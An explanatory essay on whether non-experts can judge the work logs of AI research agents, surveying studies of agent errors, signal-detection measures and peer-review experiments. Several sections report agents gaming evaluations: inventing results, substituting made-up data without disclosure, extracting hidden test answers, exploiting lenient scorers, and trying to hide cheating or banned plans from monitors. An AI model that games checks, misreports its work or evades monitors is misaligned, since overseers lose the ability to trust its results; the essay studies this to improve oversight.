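# Can non-experts judge the work logs of automated researchers?

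## What would it mean for a non-expert to judge an automated researcher's work log?

An automated researcher is an AI agent, or a team of them, that designs experiments, runs them and reports the results with little human help. An agent is a language model working in a loop. The model writes a command, a computer executes it and returns the result as text, and the model chooses its next step. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of this kind for scientific data analysis. The system works for up to 12 hours, and in an average run it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of the company's Claude model shared a forum and sent their ideas to a server that scored them. Their task was to train a strong model with only a weaker one as its teacher. After five days they had closed 97% of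 the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the strong model's best possible performance, compared with 23% for two human researchers in seven days.

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) let the agent choose even the research question. The human set a broad area, opened a terminal and supplied an access key. Each of five runs on a laptop produced a draft paper after 6.5 to 11.7 hours of active work, with no research advice from anyone.

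People who have to decide whether to believe an automated researcher's paper usually see it only after the work is done. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that scientists who use these tools must oversee them carefully and answer for the resulting research. Anthropic wants people to inspect both the results and the methods of automated researchers, and warns that the methods could in time become an "alien science" that humans struggle to verify. Inspection requires reading the work log, so it matters whether someone without training in the field can use the log to tell sound research from flawed or misleading research.

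### What a work log contains

The work log is the full record of an automated researcher's commands, code, outputs, notes, reasoning text and final report. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) calls it a trajectory, meaning a step-by-step account of each agent's actions and their results. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) also includes in the log the instructions to the model and metadata such as timestamps and error codes.

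In an invented example, a company has a program that sorts customer complaints by department, and it asks an agent to make the program more accurate. The company has set aside 500 complaints as test data, to be used only for measuring how well the program sorts complaints it wasn't trained on. At the start, the program sorts 355 of them correctly, or 71%. According to its log, the agent retrains the program under twelve different settings, scores each version on the 500 test complaints, keeps the version with the highest score, and reports a gain from 71% to 74%.

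| Layer | What it holds | In the invented log |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The task as a person wrote it | "Make the complaint sorter more accurate and report its test accuracy." |
| Reasoning text | What the model writes, step by step, before it acts | "Setting 7 has the best test score, so I will keep setting 7." |
| Commands and code | What the agent had the computer do | A script that trains twelve versions and scores each on the test file |
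| Outputs | What the computer returned | Twelve scores: 70.2, 71.4, 68.8, 72.0, 70.6, 69.4, 74.0, 71.8, 67.6, 72.6, 70.0, 71.2 |
| Notes | Reminders and messages to other agents | "All twelve settings done. Best is 7." |
| Metadata | Times, model names, error codes | Start and end of each run, no errors |
| Final report | The account meant for people | "We tried twelve settings. The best raised test accuracy from 71% to 74%." |

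The outputs deserve more trust than the other layers because they come from the computer that ran the experiment. The model writes the reasoning text, the notes and the report, and it can be wrong about what happened. In three of the five runs Fujimura reported, the agent mistook an old message for a new one after the system had compressed the earlier conversation, and it allowed itself as many as 260 extra seconds before its deadline. Fujimura therefore took all running times from separate records.

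Some systems also produce logs meant for later readers. Fujimura's agent had to file its plans before running the experiments, list the evidence for each claim, mark exploratory claims, and supply a single command that recalculates every reported number.

The invented log is misleadingly short. *Transect* (2026) describes a run in which an agent had to turn a machine learning research brief into a finished manuscript. The log recorded 554 tool calls (uses of an outside program, such as a search or a script) by the lead agent alone. The lead agent also sent out helper agents 79 times, and the system compressed the conversation eight times because it had grown too long for the model.

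Checking a record like that line by line is slow even for qualified people. For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two annotators with master's degrees in computer science each checked 20 logs of research agents, with about 155 actions and 286 claims per log. One pass through all 20 took 25 to 50 hours, or 1.25 to 2.5 hours per log.

### Who the overseer is

A non-expert overseer is someone who must accept, reject or question research in a field they have no training in. This could be a lay person with no research training at all, such as the manager who ordered the complaint sorter, or a specialist from another field, such as a chemist reading the same log. The chemist knows what a control is and why a single measurement can be misleading, but does not know the conventions and common pitfalls of machine learning.

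An expert who lacks time is a different case from a lay person, though the result can look the same from the outside. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), AI monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. Even a researcher with a single run to read may struggle. For *Atlas* (2026), Suh, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who use agents in their own work. Most said they need an hour or more to make sense of a finished run, and all 12 had trouble reconstructing what the agent had decided and why. A good summary or a better display can help these people, because they will recognise the problem once they see it. A shorter log may not help a lay person, since the invented log is already as short as a log can be and its flaw is in plain view.

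Most writing on AI oversight assumes a trained overseer. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), the role typically goes to experts in the subject or to people trained to detect AI failures. Non-experts are relevant because agents let people commission research they could not have done themselves, and because experts cannot read everything.

### Three checks on the invented log

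Anyone who can read a table can check whether the number in the report matches the output file. The overseer opens the file, finds 74.0 as the seventh score and confirms that it is the highest. In a real log, the right file may be one of hundreds, and finding it can take an afternoon.

A non-expert can also check whether the agent reported all its runs, which takes little more than patience. The script starts twelve runs, the file lists twelve scores, and the report mentions twelve settings. If the report had described setting 7 as if it were the only attempt, counting would have exposed the omission.

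The agent should not have chosen the setting by its score on the test data, and patience does not help a reader see this. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) states the rule the agent broke, that the test set should be kept apart and used only once, for the final evaluation. Trying twelve settings and keeping the best one is good practice. The agent's mistake was to report the score it had used to choose the setting as a measure of that setting's quality.

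The reason is that a score on 500 complaints depends partly on luck. If a version's true accuracy is 71%, its measured score will vary around 71% depending on which complaints are in the test set, with a standard error of √(0.71 × 0.29 / 500), or about 2.03 percentage points. Suppose the settings make no difference, so that all twelve versions have a true accuracy of 71%. The highest of twelve independent scores is on average 1.63 standard errors above the true value, which gives 71 + 1.63 × 2.03 = 74.3%. An agent that had improved nothing would therefore report an average gain of about three points.

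That calculation somewhat overstates the role of luck. Twelve versions of the same program make many of the same mistakes, so their scores are not independent, and part of the gain may be real. A reader cannot tell how much from the report's 74%. The twelve scores in the output file average 70.8%, slightly below the starting point, which is a hint, but a reader would only think to calculate the average if they knew why it mattered. The sound procedure would have been to choose among the settings on a separate batch of complaints and then score the chosen version once on the test data. Luo and colleagues add that automated researchers make the problem worse, since they can try many candidates quickly and select the most favourable.

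So a careful lay overseer performs two checks, gets two reassuring answers and approves a flawed result, even though nobody hid anything. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out three preconditions for monitoring an AI system: the relevant information must be available, the overseer must notice it, and the overseer must interpret it correctly. The invented log meets the first condition. The lay reader may meet the second by noticing the sentence about the best test score, but will probably misread it as a sign of diligence.

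Fujimura's runs show the same gap between checking numbers and judging methods. An AI reviewer reran all five draft papers from their records and reproduced the reported figures in each. It still recommended major revisions to four of them, and its main objections were about interpretation.

How much training the third check needs depends on the flaw. Luo and colleagues compare choosing on test data to testing many hypotheses without correcting for their number, a mistake that a medical statistician would recognise. Other flaws are harder for an outsider to spot. One researcher told Suh and colleagues about a single wrong if-statement that invalidated a whole experiment and was caught only because a domain expert could tell that the result looked suspicious. A checklist could prompt the lay overseer to ask about test data, but someone who already knew of that flaw would have to write the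 checklist, and it would not cover flaws that its writer had not foreseen.

### When a judgment is worth having

A non-expert overseer's judgment of a work log is meaningful if it separates flawed from sound work better than deference or blanket suspicion would, and if the overseer's confidence matches their accuracy. Deference means always accepting the agent's answer because the overseer cannot check it, and blanket suspicion means rejecting everything. An overseer can do either without opening the log.

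Two rates describe how well a reviewer separates flawed work from sound work. The hit rate is the share of flawed work that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound work that the reviewer flags. A reviewer who always defers to the researcher scores 0% on both, one who flags every log scores 100%, and one who flags three logs in ten at random scores 30%. A reviewer's flags help identify flawed work only when the hit rate is higher than the false-alarm rate.

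*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) recommends signal detection theory for analysing this kind of task. The theory separates sensitivity, how well a person can tell errors from correct work, from response bias, how readily they report an error on given evidence. The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. An overseer who flags 60% of flawed logs (the hit rate) and 30% of sound logs (the false-alarm rate) has a d′ of 0.253 + 0.524, or about 0.78. Pure guessing gives 0. Urging the overseer to be more suspicious changes their bias but not their sensitivity. To flag 90% of flawed logs with the same d′, they would also have to flag about 69% of sound ones.

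An overseer's confidence should be calibrated, and it should also be higher for sound logs than for unsound ones. If 95% of logs are sound, an overseer who gives every log a 95% chance of being sound is perfectly calibrated, but the estimates are useless because they don't distinguish between logs. It is more dangerous when an overseer sorts logs fairly well but feels certain about all of them, because that person will not know when to call for help.

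The practical meaning of the two rates depends heavily on how common flawed work is. Suppose the overseer with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 30% judges 1,000 logs, of which 50 are flawed.

| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer flags | 30 | 285 | 315 |
| Overseer passes | 20 | 665 | 685 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 315 flags, 30 (9.5%) are right, and 20 flawed logs pass. There are so many sound logs that even a moderate false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct flags. By share of correct verdicts, this overseer looks far worse than deference, with 69.5% against 95%, even though deference approves everything and finds no flaws. The percentage of correct verdicts is therefore a poor measure of an overseer unless it is reported with the detection and false-alarm rates.

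The 5% in this example is an assumption. One real figure for comparison comes from an August 2026 Anthropic study in which Claude models searched for ways to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models. A monitoring model read about 1,600 logs from that work and found attempts to cheat in 39, or 2.4%. That figure excludes honest mistakes, which would raise the share of flawed logs. If 2.4% of logs were flawed, fewer than one in twenty of the overseer's flags would be right. An equally skilled overseer would be right in two of every three flags if half of all logs were flawed.

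An overseer like this should not reject work on their own, because nine in ten rejections would hit sound research. They also can't certify work as sound, but they can help a better-qualified person choose which logs to read. If an expert has time for 315 logs, a random selection would include about 16 flawed ones, while the 315 that the overseer flagged include 30. Gaube and colleagues describe this kind of escalation, in which an overseer passes a risk they detect but cannot deal with to another layer of oversight.

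Whether the arrangement is worthwhile depends on how much a missed flaw costs. Suppose that the overseer's time is free and, generously, that the expert finds every flaw in the logs they read. Using the overseer is then better than deference if a missed flaw costs more than 10.5 times as much as having an expert read one log, because the expert reads 315 logs to find 30 flaws. Above about 34 times, having the expert read all 1,000 logs is cheaper, because the 685 extra readings would catch the remaining 20 flaws.

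The 60% hit rate is an average over different kinds of flaws. Suppose that 30 of the 50 flawed logs contain a wrong number or an unreported run, which a patient reader can find without training, and that the other 20 contain a flaw like the choice on test data, which takes training to recognize. An overseer who catches every flaw of the first kind and none of the second also has a hit rate of 60%. This overseer's approval is good evidence that the figures match the files, but no evidence that the method was sound. A second overseer with the same background would pass the same 20 logs.

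## What errors do automated researchers make, and which need expertise to see?

Studies from 2025 and 2026 found automated researchers misreporting their own numbers, an error that a patient non-expert could usually catch by comparing reports with files. But the errors that ruined whole projects were of other kinds. The table below sorts documented errors by what a reader needs in order to spot them.

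| Error | Example from a real run | What a reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| The report contradicts the record | A helper agent invented a result | The log and patience |
| The report leaves out a step | A system tested its method on data it had made up | The log, some ability to read code, and a reason to look |
| The design is flawed | An agent kept whichever random starting point scored best on the test data | Knowledge of the field's methods |
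| The judgment about what matters is poor | An agent dropped its other ideas after exploring for five hours | Knowledge of the field's open questions and earlier work |

### Reports that contradict the record

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions of two unpublished machine learning papers, let them work for six days, and then read the logs. They found five places where a subagent (a helper to the lead agent) had invented or misrepresented a result. The lead agent, which had been told to double-check its subagents, caught all five before the final draft. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that either agent had hidden or misreported data to make its paper more convincing. Before the runs, 7 of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey had expected the agents to pick out favourable results.

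Software can do much of this checking. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* reports on Anthropic's August 2026 study of fixes for misbehaving models, in which each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before it saw any results. A monitoring model compared the paper with the code, and rejected the method if the two differed or if the paper left out a detail needed to repeat the run. Some agents tried to get around the monitors. Of the 39 confirmed cases of cheating, there were 10 in which the agent copied the format of a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) in its training data and tried to hide this from the monitor, and 8 in which it disguised a banned plan. None of those attempts placed among the top three methods for its problem.

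If a monitor already compares every report with its record, a lay overseer adds little by doing the same. The overseer would help more with errors that remain even when the report matches the record.

### Steps the report leaves out

Luo and colleagues looked for four suspected failures in two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which take a research task from idea to finished paper. They invented a task that could not have been in the underlying models' training data. The systems had to learn a hidden rule that accepts or rejects strings of coloured shapes.

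| Suspected failure | Test | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | The system picks 4 of 20 datasets with disguised names | Took the first four on the list in 82% of its selections | 47% of its picks were easy datasets when it could see earlier best scores, and 18% when it could not |
| Training on test data | Wrong labels in the test data limit honest accuracy to about 70% or 80% | Not found | Not found |
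| Reporting only the flattering measure | Two equally valid measures disagree on the test data | Followed the order of the measures in its instructions | Used neither measure in 40% of runs |
| Selecting results by test score | The experimenters reverse the test scores of five candidates and leave the training scores alone | Chose the best-trained candidate in 44% of trials, down from 79% | Chose it in 32% of trials, down from 82% |

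While testing whether systems trained on test data, Luo and colleagues found a problem they were not looking for. If 20% of the test labels are wrong at random, even a perfect program will score only about 80%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in two runs with that limit. In two more runs, with a limit of 70%, it reported 97.5% and 100%. It got these scores because it had used only part of the data or made up its own dataset, not because it had trained on the test data. The finished papers sometimes did not mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs and disclosed it in neither paper.

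Someone who reads only the paper sees an excellent result. A reader who also has the log can compare the file named in the instructions with the file that the script loads. This takes some ability to read code but no training in machine learning. The reader still needs a reason to look, and must then decide whether the substitution matters. The reason stated in Agent Laboratory's log for inventing data was faster training or prototyping, which sounds sensible to anyone who does not know that the final score also came from the invented data.

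To measure how much a log helps, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 projects for each of the four failures, half of them flawed. Where the systems had produced too few natural examples, the researchers inserted the flaw by hand. An auditor judged each project once from the paper alone and once with the log and code as well. Its accuracy rose from 51%, about chance, to 74%.

| Flaw | Hit rate, paper only | False-alarm rate, paper only | Hit rate, with log and code | False-alarm rate, with log and code |
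|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Training on test data | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of measures | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selecting results by test score | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

The auditor was a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and no human took the test. Its instructions described the flaw to look for in each project, guidance that a lay overseer lacks. The result shows that logs contain evidence that papers leave out, but not whether a person could find it.

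Even with this help, the auditor was only modestly accurate. Its sensitivity, d′, rose from 0.07 to 1.31, but it still flagged 30% of sound projects. If only 5% of projects were flawed, about one in eight of the projects it flagged would actually be flawed. It did worst on selection by test score, the flaw in the twelve-settings log, missing a third of those cases even when it had the log and instructions that described the flaw. Newer models would probably do better, since this one dates from May 2025.

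### Flawed designs

A report can describe every step accurately and still rest on a bad experiment. Nine Claude agents produced several examples in Anthropic's April 2026 study, where they trained a strong model with a weak teacher. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) lists the ways the agents raised their score without solving the problem.

The strong model was supposed to learn from the weak teacher's labels. On mathematics questions, the agents noticed that the most common answer was often correct, so they didn't need the teacher. On programming questions, they ran the candidate programs to see which ones worked. They also trained many copies of a model from different random starting points, kept the copy with the best test score, and used it to train the next generation. This repeats the mistake from the twelve-settings log in every round. Finally, they worked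 out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time, resubmitting, and checking whether the score rose.

Extracting answers from the scoring server would look like cheating to almost anyone. But running a program to see whether it works seems sensible, and is wrong here only because the experiment was meant to find out how much a strong model can learn from a weak teacher. A reader who has forgotten that purpose, or never understood it, has no grounds to object.

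Despite their expertise, none of the researchers had predicted any of these exploits, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work. Under looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same exploits.

Wen and colleagues learned more about which of the agents' methods were worth keeping by running new experiments. They applied two methods to kinds of data that the agents had not used to develop them. One worked for both mathematics and programming, the other only for mathematics. They also tried a leading method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, where it gained half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspect that they had not set up the method well for the larger model. Even an expert could not have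 learned of this failure from the original work log, because the log ended before anyone tried the method at that scale.

Anthropic's August study closed some of these loopholes. The agents submitted trained models and never saw the test questions. A hidden benchmark measured whether their improvements carried over, and the top method beat the untrained model on it for all ten kinds of misbehaviour. Transfer to a production model also went better. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and after about 60 hours that version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released model.

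Chen and colleagues consider this kind of work comparatively safe to automate because a benchmark measures whether a fix works, so no fallible human has to judge it. They limit the claim to problems that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. On such problems an overseer needs to trust the score and can largely ignore the reasoning that led to it, but somebody still has to understand what the score measures.

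In the study by Chen and colleagues, the agents' best method beat the best idea from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven problems that the researchers worked on. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and luck inflates the agents' figure because it is the highest of roughly 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues point out both limits and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. A lay reader who saw only the scores would not know about these limits and would think the agents had beaten the researchers in a direct comparison.

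The other result concerns side effects. The study used a check to disqualify methods that damaged the model's general abilities. A method failed only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its score lay below the interval for the untrained model. With 200 to 300 questions per test, that required a drop of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods lowered the model's score on a test of following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, and all ten passed. Chen and colleagues say that the check rules out a collapse but does not certify that abilities are unchanged. Someone who reads "passed" in a log, and does not know how wide an interval 200 questions produce, will assume that nothing was lost.

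Agents sometimes disclose their own exploits. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) applied a research agent to problems in mathematics, physics, computing and astronomy, and recorded four incidents in which the agent exploited lenient scoring. In one, the task was to build the smallest possible neural network that adds two ten-digit numbers. The agent reduced the parameter count to one by writing four of the network's weights into the program as constants, which the scorer did not count. It listed this loophole in its final message, when asked about risks for reviewers. In another incident, the task was to find planets from the dips in brightness they cause when they pass in front of a star. The agent wrote in its notebook that "extra credit lies in uncapped single events", and submitted 240 of them.

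Ganesan describes reading the notebooks as a low-effort way to detect problems. Non-experts can do this, since they need no astronomy to understand a sentence about extra credit. But it would have missed the other two incidents, in which the agents disclosed nothing. In one, the agent reported dips of 500% to 1,200% in a star's light, which a non-expert might question because a planet cannot block more than 100% of the light. In the other, the scoring formula gave too much partial credit, so an unconfirmed quantum error-correcting code outscored a confirmed one. A reader would need to know the subject to notice. Four incidents from one operator cannot establish how often agents disclose such problems, and Ganesan did not search the logs systematically for more.

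One of Ganesan's fully automated runs contained a design flaw that someone with no special knowledge could have spotted. An agent had chosen to look for a smaller sorting network, a fixed list of comparisons that puts any 31 items in order. It also wrote the scoring program, which mistakenly gave smaller networks lower scores. Tests on known cases, an adversarial audit with 23 attempted exploits, and an independent check of the result all missed the error. They tested whether the program accepted valid networks, but not whether it gave smaller networks higher scores.

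### Poor judgment about what matters

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested made few mistakes in carrying out their experiments, but both of the agents' papers failed. The test was a "shadow evaluation", in which an agent works on the question of a paper that is not yet public, and an author of that paper grades the outcome as a conference reviewer would. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with $3,000 for model use, further credits for experiments, and open web access. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code that reproduced every result. On a scale from 1 to 6, the graders gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1.

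One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but after five hours it had some basic positive results from the first and ignored the other two. The second question was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble the data it learned from. Kirgis and colleagues found in that agent's log that it had tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with 110 hours remaining. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called the step from a few failed attempts to a general impossibility "a huge leap".

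A lay reader might notice that leap, since it is a fault of ordinary logic. They would find it harder to see that the experiments were too small to reject an idea, or that the idea deserved a second attempt, because the agent formed a hypothesis, tested it, accepted a negative result and moved on, which is how textbooks describe good science. Both graders had spent months on the same questions and started from similar ideas, so they knew how much further those ideas could be developed.

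The agents had also recorded many of their own weaknesses. Each could send its draft to a reviewing subagent, and these reviews included many of the objections the human graders later made, such as the use of hand-picked examples. But each review listed 9 to 20 weaknesses, compared with the human graders' seven and five, and gave the fatal ones no more weight than the trivial ones. In response to the reviews, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats but left the experiments largely unchanged. The decisive objection will be in such a review, but nothing will show an untrained overseer which one it is.

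The verdicts were no better as a guide. The reviewing subagents correctly rejected every draft, but both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the same reviewers would have accepted a good one. One outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts of both papers. Both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports, where a lay overseer would have read it.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had their own answers to defend. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw most of the same failures. That agent used up its budget in just over two days. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses and had only a few hundred dollars left to write the paper.

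The research group Epoch AI has since tested newer, stronger models on its own work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the output by the standards they apply to human work. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

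Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports on a November round that included newer models. None of the six models tested met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

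Kirgis and colleagues described much the same weaknesses in models several generations older. With an average of 82%, most of what a reader sees is good, which makes the remaining faults easier to overlook. The overseer also cannot simply ask the model which of two pieces of work is better, because the models in Hong's tests preferred their own output to better work by people.

### Training on approval

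A growing share of automated researchers' errors may take expertise to see. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that this could happen without any intent to deceive. The paper is about alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended.

The argument begins with a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success. Fuzzy tasks don't, and reasonable experts may disagree about the results. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those that people misjudge systematically, such as deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a large one. If developers train an agent on human approval of such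 work, they reward it for whatever looks right to reviewers, so training removes only the errors that reviewers notice.

To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose reviewers catch 80 of the 100 obvious errors in a body of research and 10 of the 100 subtle ones. Suppose also that training removes each kind of error in proportion to how often reviewers catch it.

| | Before training | After training |
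|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 100 | 20 |
| Subtle errors | 100 | 90 |
| All errors | 200 | 110 |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 90 (45%) | 25 (23%) |
| Errors that escape | 110 | 85 |

The research has improved, but much less than it would seem to a manager who counts the errors reviewers report. That count has fallen by 72%, while the number of errors reviewers miss has fallen by only 23%, from 110 to 85. The reviewers are as skilled as before, but they now catch fewer than one error in four.

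That calculation assumes that training removes errors, but Bowkis and colleagues warn that training could also make errors harder to spot. In the example, training suppresses 80 obvious errors, and if 28 or more of them came back in subtle form, more errors would escape than before. Whether approval training helps or harms therefore depends on how often it disguises errors instead of correcting them, and Bowkis and colleagues give no measurement of this.

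A 2024 experiment suggests that models do disguise their errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and others trained language models on human approval, then had people with limited time judge the models' answers to reading questions and programming problems. After training, the models convinced people more often but were no better at the tasks, and people accepted more wrong answers. The judges saw single answers from models that are now old, not research logs, so the size of the effect may be different for the logs of automated researchers.

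The errors that a lay overseer is likely to miss depend on who gave the feedback that shaped the agent. If experts gave it, the remaining errors are mostly ones that experts overlooked, and a lay person has little chance of finding them. An agent shaped by lay feedback may still make errors that an expert would spot at once, but a lay overseer will tend to miss them for the same reasons the earlier lay reviewers did.

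Bowkis and colleagues add two reasons why even a careful reading of each log might fail. First, agents make mistakes that people would not think to look for. In an experiment on whether a model schemes, for example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Second, errors can arise between studies. Ten sound papers may all rest on the same unstated assumption. A reader who treats them as independent evidence would then be far too confident, and this error would not appear in any of the ten logs.

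### Whether checking is easier than producing

The main reply to this pessimism is that judging work takes less skill and effort than doing it. Jan Leike argued this in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, written while he was at OpenAI. Football spectators can see who is winning without being able to play. Buyers can compare phones they could not build, and employers judge staff in far less time than the work takes. In a later talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike said the principle also holds for academic research, including alignment research.

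His evidence on research comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference that has twice had two committees review the same papers. Writing such a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet the committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Kirgis and colleagues cite the same experiments as a sign that peer review is weak, because the other committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

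Both descriptions fit the data. If the committees disagreed on 23% of papers, and each rejected about half of what the other accepted, then each accepted about 23% of the total. Two committees that each accepted 23% of papers at random would agree on 65% of them (0.23² + 0.77²). The real committees agreed on 77%, about 12 percentage points better than chance. That supports Leike's claim that reviews carry information, but it gives little reason to rely on any one verdict, and two committees that agree can both be wrong.

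Anthropic's April study offers more direct evidence. Wen and colleagues, including Leike, report that understanding and verifying the agents' methods took them far less time than coming up with those methods would have. They expect this to change if developers reward agents only for results, since agents may then find methods that work for reasons nobody can understand.

A comment on the LessWrong post *A minimal viable product for alignment* argues that if reviewers' approval is the target, strategies that fool reviewers earn the same reward as good research. Bowkis and colleagues raise a similar objection. According to the comment, it then doesn't matter whether checking takes less effort than producing, because the producer has learned what the checker overlooks. Leike partly concedes this, noting that work built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate. His example is a hidden backdoor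 that someone can plant in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. An evaluator who didn't know this was possible would miss it when reading the training code.

All of this evidence comes from people who know the field. NeurIPS reviewers are mostly machine learning researchers, and Wen and colleagues were checking solutions to a problem they had designed themselves. Leike's own examples suggest that the advantage shrinks when the judge lacks the means to check. He writes that food supplements often do not contain what their labels claim, and that poor products flood the market because buyers lack the laboratory equipment to test them. Buyers can only take the supplement and see how they feel. Similarly, the manager who ordered the complaint sorter can use it and see whether complaints reach the right department, which would eventually expose an inflated accuracy figure.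 Bowkis and colleagues point out that this kind of correction may come too late for research whose conclusions nobody can safely try out, such as a finding that a new AI system is harmless.

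## How many errors do experts find in research they review?

Experts miss most of the serious errors in the papers they check. Several experiments have measured this by planting errors in papers and counting how many the reviewers find. A non-expert overseer who misses most of the flaws in a work log may therefore be doing no worse than a qualified reviewer would, so non-experts should be compared with experts working under similar conditions.

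### Planted errors in medical papers

The largest experiments took place at the BMJ, a general medical journal. In a 1998 study, Fiona Godlee of the BMJ and two colleagues inserted eight errors into a paper that the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two errors. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. Godlee's team hid the authors' names from some reviewers and asked some to sign their reports, but neither measure changed how many errors reviewers found.

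Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger test with 607 BMJ reviewers. Each reviewer received the same three papers, and each paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33% of the nine. Individual reviewers differed widely. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the weaknesses of peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper.

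Reviewers most often spotted biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. Schroter and colleagues warn editors that reviewers are particularly likely to miss errors concerning a study's context. Randomisation is a standard topic in medical training, whereas judging context requires knowledge of the surrounding research. Automated researchers' poor judgment about what matters is the same kind of problem, so even experts may often overlook it.

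These figures may understate what reviewers can do, because someone who has found two fatal flaws can already reject the paper and may not list the rest. But a real work log is unlikely to contain nine major flaws, and if it contains only one, a reviewer who misses it will find no major flaws at all. If each reviewer has a 29% chance of noticing that flaw, the chance that at least one of three independent reviewers notices it is 64% (1 − 0.71³). For a subtle error that only one reviewer in ten notices, the chance would be 27%.

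The experiments also give no false-alarm rate, because every paper the reviewers received was flawed. Without that rate, nobody can calculate the reviewers' sensitivity, d′, from these results.

### Training and experience

Short training courses have helped experienced reviewers only slightly. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues randomly assigned BMJ reviewers to a workshop, a self-taught package or no training. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, reviewed ten trials in *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023). It reports that trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers 2.7, but it has low confidence in the estimated difference. In the BMJ trial, the benefit was no longer apparent six months after the training, according to a summary by ASAPbio, a non-profit that works on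 scientific publishing.

Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection. The trial included no sound papers for comparison, so we can't tell whether reviewers became better at detecting flaws or only more willing to object.

Credentials are a poor guide to who reviews well. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, surveyed 306 experienced reviewers at a specialty journal. The journal's editors had rated 2,856 of their reviews over four years. Most of the variables examined, including academic rank and formal training in statistics or critical appraisal, did not predict the ratings. The ratings reflect editors' opinions of the reviews, so they don't directly measure how many errors the reviewers caught.

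Specific expertise seems to improve peer review more than training or checklists do. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a 2016 review of 22 randomised trials, found little evidence that either training or checklists improve reviews. In two of the trials, adding a reviewer with statistical expertise improved the final manuscripts, though both trials took place at a single journal.

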